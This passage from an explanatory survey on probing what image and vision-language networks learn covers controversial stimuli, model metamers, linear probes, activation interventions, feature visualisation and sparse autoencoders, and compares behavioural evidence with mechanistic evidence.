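where $p_A(a)$ is the probability, according to A, that the image contains an $a$. Suppose A gives 0.9 for a 7 and 0.2 for a 3, while B gives 0.85 for a 3 and 0.4 for a 7. The four numbers are 0.9, 0.8, 0.85 and 0.6, so the score is 0.6, and B's partial belief in a 7 is what holds it down. Golan and colleagues wanted at least 0.75. They needed all four terms because they let each model detect several digits in an image, or none.

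This experiment studied human observers and treated the networks as competing theories of how people see. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 controversial images, 20 for every pair of nine models, and in 100 ordinary handwritten digits. The best predictor of their ratings was a model that learns what images of each digit look like and classifies an image by which digit best accounts for it. Ordinary classifiers, which learn only to tell digits apart, predicted the ratings significantly worse overall. On the ordinary digits alone, however, they predicted the ratings better than that model did.

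A second experiment, with 60 people and seven models trained on small colour photographs, again favoured a model whose training included learning what images look like. No model in either experiment reached the noise ceiling. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) later extended the approach to judgements of how different two faces look.

The method has a blind spot, though, because two models that share a mistake never disagree about it.

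Reznik and colleagues found another reason for caution in their results with four adversarially trained networks. The networks agreed with people about half the time on pictures made to make them disagree with each other, but 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on pictures made to make other pairs of networks disagree. A network thus seems considerably more human-like on images that were not designed with it in mind, as is the case whenever developers test a new network on an existing set of images.

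Controversial images could also help show what a particular network has learned. One would build a second network that can follow only a known rule, as BagNet can use only small patches, and search for images on which the two give different answers. BagNet and ResNet-50 differed in this way on the distractors with one short segment, although Funke and colleagues devised that variant themselves rather than finding it by such a search.

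### Images that a network treats as identical

Metamers are physically different stimuli that a system processes as if they were the same. For example, a mixture of red and green light can look exactly like pure yellow light. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for neural networks and tested whether people could still recognise them (*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*).

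Let $\phi(x)$ be the network's activity at some stage in response to a photograph $x$. The program starts from white noise $x'$ and keeps adjusting its pixels to reduce

$$\frac{\lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x) \rVert}{\lVert \phi(x) \rVert}.$$

If two images produce the same activity at one stage of a network, they also produce the same activity at every later stage, and the network gives them the same label. Suppose a stage keeps only the sum of two pixels. The pairs (0.2, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5) are then metamers, because both sum to 1. A person sees an edge in the first pair and plain grey in the second, but no later stage can distinguish them.

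Metamers are therefore harder to explain away than fooling images. A network may label a pattern "bagel" because its list has nothing more suitable, and a longer list might separate the pattern from real bagels. With a metamer, a longer list or a different question would make no difference, because the later stages receive the same activity for both images. (In practice the match is only very close. Feather and colleagues accepted an image only if its activity was far more similar to the photograph's than chance would produce and the network gave both the same label.)

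The study tested ten vision networks trained on labelled pictures, five of them on larger datasets than usual. People chose one of 16 categories for each image. Metamers from early stages looked much like the original photographs, but recognition fell stage by stage and was near chance at the last, where many of the images resembled noise. The same happened with two networks that recognise spoken words, and with vision networks trained without labels. Training on stylised pictures, which reduces the preference for texture, did not make the metamers easier to recognise. Adversarial training did, but metamers from late stages never became as recognisable as photographs.

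Other networks also mostly failed to recognise the late metamers of an ordinary network. Across all the models and stages, how well other networks recognised a set of metamers closely tracked how well people did. Feather and colleagues concluded that many of the differences a network ignores are specific to that network. This fits the later finding that networks agree with people least on images designed for them. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) studies this question using groups of networks, and *MAME* describes a search for metamers guided by human feedback.

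Individual people might have such peculiarities too, but nobody can test this in the same way because the method requires the observer's exact internal responses. Feather and colleagues doubt that such peculiarities are inevitable, since several changes to the networks' training or design reduced them.

The researchers asked people to recognise the images, not to tell them apart from the originals. A person may notice a change in background that has nothing to do with the object, and a network does not need to respond to that change. Because the recognition test allows for such differences, a metamer from a late layer that people cannot recognise at all is good evidence that the network does not respond to something people need to recognise the object.

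Passing the metamer test proves very little. A program that only copied its input would pass perfectly, because no image other than the original photograph would produce the same activity. A network's early stages do well for much the same reason. Making metamers also requires access to the network's internal activity, so a tester who can only submit images and read the answers cannot make them.

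## What examining the network's internals adds

Besides making metamers, someone with a copy of a network can record the number that each unit produces for a picture, change some of those numbers before the network finishes, and see whether the answer changes. This gives mechanistic evidence, as opposed to behavioural evidence, which comes from inputs and outputs alone. Mechanistic evidence can eliminate many possible rules at once. BagNet's design, for example, rules out the use of global shape for every image, tested or not. Few networks are that easy to read, so for the others researchers need ways to work out which internal features cause an answer.

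### Linear probes and concept vectors

A layer's activity for a picture is a list of numbers $z$, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from $z$. For stripes, for example, the researcher records the layer's activity for pictures with and without stripes, trains the classifier to separate the two groups with a flat boundary, and tests it on new pictures. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) defines the concept activation vector as the direction perpendicular to this boundary.

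An even simpler way to get a concept vector is to subtract one average from another. If $P$ is the set of pictures with the concept and $N$ the set without it,

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} z(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} z(x).$$

Suppose a layer has two units, and its average activity is (5, 5) for striped pictures and (2, 1) for the rest. The difference is (3, 4), which becomes (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. Multiplying each average by this direction, number by number, and adding the results gives scores of 7 and 2, so a sensible cut-off is the midpoint, 4.5. A new picture with activity (4, 2) scores 4.0, so the probe classifies it as not striped.

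The direction also allows a first test of what the network does with the concept. If $p_k$ is the network's confidence in class $k$, then

$$S_k(x) = \nabla_z\, p_k \cdot v$$

is the rate at which that confidence would rise if the activity moved slightly in the direction $v$. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, computed this for a "dog" direction in a ResNet-50. Moving towards "dog" raised the confidence in dog breeds for about 70% of dog pictures. For most other classes the figure was close to the 50% one would expect from an irrelevant direction.

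It is harder to tell whether a probe has found the intended concept or something that usually accompanies it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained probes for 148 kinds of object, such as horses and cars, with an average accuracy of 81%. For each object, they then trained a second probe on pictures that the first had wrongly classified as containing it, so the second "horse" probe never trained on a picture of a horse. The second probes still detected the real objects with 74% accuracy. Their directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 to those of the original probes, compared with 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet". The researchers conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from correlates such as grass.

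A weakness of this experiment is that the first probe chose the second probe's training pictures. If the first had detected the shape of a horse's body, its false alarms would include cows, and the second could have learned the shape from them. A more direct test is to replace the pictures' backgrounds with random ones. This lowered the ordinary probes' accuracy from 83% to 55%, where guessing would give 50%. Some of that drop may be due to the odd look of the composites. Probes trained to respond only where the object was should depend less on the background, but they reached only 59%. Still, a probe's accuracy on ordinary pictures clearly does not show which feature it detects, and neither did the accuracy of the networks themselves.

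### Present inside but unused

Even a probe that detects exactly the right concept shows only that the information is present in the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that probes can succeed on activity that does not affect the network's output.

Three hypothetical face-detection networks all label ordinary portraits correctly. Network A responds to skin colour and computes nothing about eyes. Networks B and C compute information about both skin colour and eyes, but B's face score depends only on skin colour and C's only on eyes.

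| Network | A probe finds eyes | Removing the "eye" activity changes the face score |
|---|---|---|
| A | no | no |
| B | yes | no |
| C | yes | yes |

A picture of an electrical outlet might distinguish C from the other two. But no picture can distinguish A from B, because they give the same answer to every input. They have learned the same concept, since a network's answers define its learned concept. Their internal difference would still matter to a developer who wanted a detector that uses eyes, because B would probably be easier to retrain.

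Researchers mainly intervene on a network's activity in three ways. With $v$ scaled to length 1, they can remove a direction, copy its value from the activity $z_B$ for another picture, or amplify it by some amount $\alpha$:

$$z - (z \cdot v)\,v, \qquad z + (z_B \cdot v - z \cdot v)\,v, \qquad z + \alpha v .$$

The remaining layers then run as usual on the altered activity. Lin and colleagues did a partial removal when they scaled down the directions they had found using noise, and this improved object discovery.

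Removing the stripe direction from the activity (4, 2) gives (1.6, −1.2). In many networks a unit cannot produce a negative number, so the later layers have never received values like these. If the network's answer then changes, it might be because the values are unfamiliar rather than because the stripe information is gone. Pictures that are 95% masked raise the same problem. Copying in a value from another real picture is usually safer, though the combination may still be new to the network.

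### A blank patch labelled "human"

The vision-language model Qwen2-VL labelled a plain grey square "human". This could have at least three causes. The image encoder might produce face-like activity even for a blank input. The words "a human face" in the question might activate a concept that carries over into the answer. Or the model might default to "human" when the evidence is weak, because of a constant offset in its final scores.

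Suppose also that researchers have located a component for each of these. The explanations then predict different changes in the score for "human".

| Alteration | If face-like activity is the cause | If the question's words are the cause | If a default is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| remove the "face" direction from the image's activity | falls | stays the same | stays the same |
| remove the "human" direction from the question's activity | stays the same | falls | stays the same |
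| subtract the constant offset | stays about the same | stays about the same | falls |

The alteration has to be narrow. Replacing all of the network's activity for the image with its activity for a photograph of a teapot would probably change the answer under every explanation, because this would both remove the face-like activity and add evidence for a teapot strong enough to outweigh a default or a hint in the question.

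Researchers also learn more by measuring how far an answer leads its best rival than by recording only which answer wins. Suppose the face-like activity adds 2 points to the score for "human" and the question's words add 3, while the best rival answer starts 1 point ahead. "Human" then wins by 4 points. Its lead falls to 2 without the face-like activity and to 1 without the influence of the words, so the label stays "human" both times. Someone who looked only at the label in these two tests would conclude that neither matters. The drop in the lead shows how much each contributes. Removing both changes the label, just as covering both eyes has an effect when covering one at a time does not.

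Behavioural controls can provide some of this evidence with less effort. Qwen2-VL also described a person when it received no image, so face-like activity from the blank patch cannot be necessary for that behaviour. An intervention would test whether such activity contributes when the patch is present. Finding the right components to alter is difficult, and several methods for doing so have proved less reliable than they appear.

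### Pictures of what excites a unit

One way to find out what a unit detects is feature visualisation, which runs gradient ascent on the unit's activity instead of on a class score. The usual version slightly rotates, rescales and crops the picture between steps so that it doesn't end up as static.

The idea also partly works on brains. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) describes pictures optimised to excite particular areas of the human brain. The pictures for a face-selective area contained recognisable parts of faces, and they activated that area when people viewed them in a scanner. With a network, the program measures the unit's response at every step, so the final picture is already known to excite the unit. Further tests are needed to show whether the picture reveals anything about how the unit responds to ordinary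 photographs.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues showed in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) that feature visualisation, which optimises a picture to excite a unit, may reveal nothing about what the unit responds to in photographs. They added a small circuit to a trained network, including a classifier that distinguishes photographs from pictures being optimised. For photographs, the circuit's output copied a unit that responds to feathers. For pictures being optimised, it copied a unit that responds to doughnuts. Anyone who visualised the output would therefore see doughnuts, although it did not respond to doughnuts in photographs. Doing this to the whole last layer lowered the network's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a second method, they made all 512 units in a layer of another network produce nearly the same picture without changing that network's accuracy.

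These results require someone to tamper with the network, so they mainly concern a regulator who receives a network from a company with something to hide. But Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered network, Inception-V1. They compared its activity for a picture optimised for one class with its activity for photographs of that class and of other classes. In the first two-thirds of the layers, activity for the optimised picture was hardly more similar to activity for photographs of the same class than to activity for photographs of unrelated classes. It became more similar only in the last third. The network therefore uses largely different processing to classify an optimised picture as "cat" than to classify a photograph of a cat.

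They also proved that knowing which inputs produce a unit's highest and lowest activity is not, in general, enough to predict its activity for other inputs. Take two units that respond to a single number $x$ between 0 and 1, one with activity $x$ and the other with activity $x^{10}$. Both are lowest at 0 and highest at 1, so their visualisations are identical. At $x = 0.8$, the first has an activity of 0.8 and the second only 0.11. The proof concerns guarantees for every possible unit, so visualisations might still be helpful for the units that training tends to produce.

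Several studies have tested how well optimised pictures help people predict a unit's activity. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), participants predicted which of two new pictures would strongly excite a unit. Optimised pictures helped them do better than chance, but photographs that strongly excited the unit helped more. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) used a task closer to an intervention. People judged which of two places in a photograph, when covered by a square, would change the unit's activity more. They were right 68% of the time with optimised pictures, 66% to 67% with other aids such as ordinary photographs, and 60% with no aid. So optimised pictures carry information, but apparently not much more than a few well-chosen photographs. Newer methods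 may do better. In an experiment with 174 people in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), the choice of method affected how often they picked the right photograph.

Even these modest successes need a control. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the usual task, in which people see the pictures that excite a unit most and least and then choose between two new ones. But they replaced the most exciting pictures with ones from the middle of the ranking, which say almost nothing about what the unit detects. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, presumably by working out what the unit does *not* respond to. An earlier study had rated the ResNet-50 as easier to interpret, at 83% to 80%. Measured from these baselines, the order reverses, to 23 points against 26. (This assumes that the two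 kinds of clue simply add up, which nobody has shown.)

Colin and colleagues therefore designed a task without a pair to choose from. People saw an optimised picture and nine photographs with maps of where the feature responded in each, then clicked where they thought it would respond in a new photograph. On a scale where chance is 50, a transformer trained on labels scored 86, and four newer models trained without such labels scored between 71 and 80. DINOv2 had the lowest score of the six models tested, yet people were most confident when describing its features, so being able to name a feature is a poor sign that the name is right.

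### Sparse autoencoders

Colin and colleagues did not test single units. Many units respond to several unrelated things, and a popular explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks represent more features than they have units by giving each feature its own direction. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller-scale network that tries to find these directions. It turns the activity $x$ into a long list of numbers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, mostly zeros, and then tries to rebuild the activity from them:

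$$x \approx \hat{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\, d_j + b .$$

Each $d_j$ is a direction that the autoencoder learns, $a_j \ge 0$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $b$ is a constant. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training objective as

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j a_j ,$$

averaged over many inputs. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once.

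Suppose the activity is (3, 4), the constant is zero, and the autoencoder has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activity perfectly as 3 of the first plus 4 of the second, or as 5 of the third alone. The penalties are 7λ and 5λ, so training favors the single feature. The method's main advantage over linear probes is that researchers don't have to name a concept in advance. They name each feature after looking at the inputs that activate it.

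Even if an autoencoder reconstructs a network's activity well, the directions it finds may not be the ones the network uses. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activity from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with some directions far more common than others. Four leading autoencoder designs each reproduced about 71% of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, the fourth design recovered 99.9%, so the failure depends on both the data and the design.

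The researchers then used real language models, where nobody knows the true directions, to compare ordinary autoencoders with versions in which some parts were fixed at random values or had to stay close to them. The restricted versions scored 0.87, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, on how easy their features were to explain, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on making targeted changes to the model's behaviour. Such similar scores are a serious problem for the measures, but they are weaker evidence that the features themselves are arbitrary, because the restricted versions could still learn a good deal. In one of them, each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which leaves up to 36% of its squared length free to adapt.

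In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2026) found that autoencoders for language models with random weights got automated interpretability scores similar to those for trained models. A random network still passes on patterns in its input, so features that people can easily name may describe the text rather than anything the network learned.

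Practical tests have also been disappointing. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported trying to detect harmful requests to a language model, including requests disguised in ways missing from the training data. Probes that used a sparse autoencoder's features did worse than linear probes on the raw activity. This and other results led the team to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, likewise found no consistent gain over simple methods.

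Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that DeepMind had used the wrong test, because even an autoencoder that split the activity perfectly into human concepts might not produce a better classifier. Marks thought a fairer test would have a person look through the features and block those that should not affect the answer. The DeepMind team found the features helpful for spotting misleading correlations in its own data, though it thought simpler methods would probably have found those correlations too. Sparse autoencoders therefore seem most useful for suggesting what a network might have learned, and several people on both sides of the discussion described them that way.

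In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared the standard measures of how interpretable an autoencoder's features are, along with a new one of their own, on vision models. The measures did not correlate with one another, so a high score on any one of them is weak evidence that the features are interpretable.

### Features that respond across media

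People can recognise a cat in a photograph, a cartoon or the written word "cat", so a network whose features respond to all three would seem to have something closer to a human concept. Neuroscientists found brain cells that respond this way in 2005. One cell in a patient's brain responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name.

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found similar units in CLIP. One responded to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, to drawings of him and to the written word "spider". A face unit in the older Inception network hardly responded to drawings of faces or to text. Goh and colleagues judged 76% of the 50 units they sampled from one CLIP layer to be interpretable. For a unit that responds to Donald Trump, they also labelled about 650 pictures by hand, including some that produced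 only weak responses. More than 90% of the pictures with the strongest responses were related to him, but the unit also responded weakly to people he had worked with, such as Mike Pence.

These units link different media much as human concepts do, but their boundaries differ. For example, the Spider-Man unit also responds to spiders, which people distinguish from the hero. Goh and colleagues compare such units to topics and warn that calling them "concept neurons" could lead people to overinterpret them.

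The link to writing also causes mistakes that people rarely make. When Goh and colleagues wrote "iPod" several times over a picture of a meerkat, CLIP classified it as an iPod with 95.5% confidence. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the same work, describes a finance unit that responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Dollar signs on a picture of a dog could make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. People can tell a written word from the object it names, but in CLIP both contributed to the same score, as they would in a HappyFaces classifier that had learned to go by either.

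OpenAI's researchers also searched CLIP for a San Francisco unit and found none, even though CLIP could often tell that a photograph came from the city. They suspected that the information was spread over many units. Failing to find a concept inside a network is therefore weak evidence that the concept is missing, just as a wrong answer is weak evidence that a network lacks an ability.

Later work also altered units to see how the output changed. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports units in language models that respond to the content of images, and shows that altering them can remove a concept from the model's captions.

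*Visual Features Across Modalities* (Tarng, Goel and Kauvar, October 2025) describes preliminary experiments at Anthropic on faces drawn in text, either with keyboard characters or in SVG code, which lists shapes and their coordinates. The researchers removed any comments that named parts of the face. In Claude Haiku 3.5, one sparse-autoencoder feature responded to the eyes in both kinds of drawing and to descriptions of eyes in several languages.

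The feature's activation depended on context. An @ sign alone did not activate it, but an @ sign below a few characters suggesting a forehead did. In an SVG drawing of a dog, the ears and nose also partly activated eye features. After the researchers moved the code for the mouth away from the eyes, the mouth feature responded most strongly to the dog's red collar. Tarng and colleagues call the effect an LLM version of face pareidolia.

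The resemblance is only partial, because a part's position in the picture determines whether people see it as an eye, while the model was also affected by the part's position in the code. In a dog that a person had drawn, the code for the nose came before the code for the eyes, and no nose feature responded. Moving the nose line below the eyes produced a response, although the drawing should look the same. A language model reads from beginning to end, so it has no context for interpreting the first shape it reaches. The missing response may reflect that limit rather than an odd concept of noses.

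The researchers then asked a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to draw a face in the same style as a smiling one, while suppressing a feature linked to producing the word "smile". The model drew a frown, and with weaker suppression it drew a straight mouth. Features like this, which precede the model's own use of a concept, worked better for changing drawings than features that respond to the concept in the input. One would expect this if a network can detect something without using it for the task at hand. However, Tarng and colleagues give examples rather than success rates, so it is unclear how often such changes work.

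### Why each kind of evidence needs the other

Directions inside a network do not come with names, so Chiaburu and colleagues built a way to name them automatically. A captioning model describes each patch of a picture. A language model takes the captions from five pictures that strongly activate a feature and produces a guess about what the pictures have in common. A language model then uses this guess to predict the feature's activity in other pictures, some that also activate it strongly and some chosen at random. The guess's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

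If the five pictures are all portraits, "face", "skin" and "two dark spots above a bar" may describe them equally well, and random pictures of bridges and fruit will not help us choose between these names. The network's training labels have the same problem, and the same perceptual tests can address it here if we measure the feature's activity instead of the network's answer. If the feature responded to electrical outlets that look like faces, that would count against "skin". If it still responded after the parts were shuffled, as happened in Sharma and colleagues' macaques, that would count against "face".

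Intervening on the network cannot replace these tests. If the network relies on dark spots to detect faces, removing a direction that represents dark spots will lower its face score, and a researcher who had named that direction "face" would take the drop as confirmation of the name. Korznikov and colleagues also found that partly random autoencoders made targeted changes as well as ordinary ones did, which suggests that a successful intervention is weak support for a feature's name.

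Perceptual tests often don't show what caused a network's response, and intervening on its internals can help. For example, Carter and colleagues' pixel subsets left open whether a network relies on bamboo to recognise a giant panda. One could look for a bamboo direction, remove it from the network's activity for ordinary photographs of pandas, and measure how far the "panda" score falls. The photographs used to find the direction should show bamboo without pandas, or the probe might learn to detect pandas instead. To check that the direction represents bamboo, one would test whether it responds to bamboo in a garden but not to a panda in the snow.

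The result would hold only for the photographs in the experiment, since the network might rely on something else in others. But it would lead to a prediction about new photographs. If removing the direction halves the lead of "panda" over the next-best label, that lead should shrink by a similar amount for pandas photographed on a bare concrete floor. Someone with no access to the network's internals could check this with a few dozen pictures.
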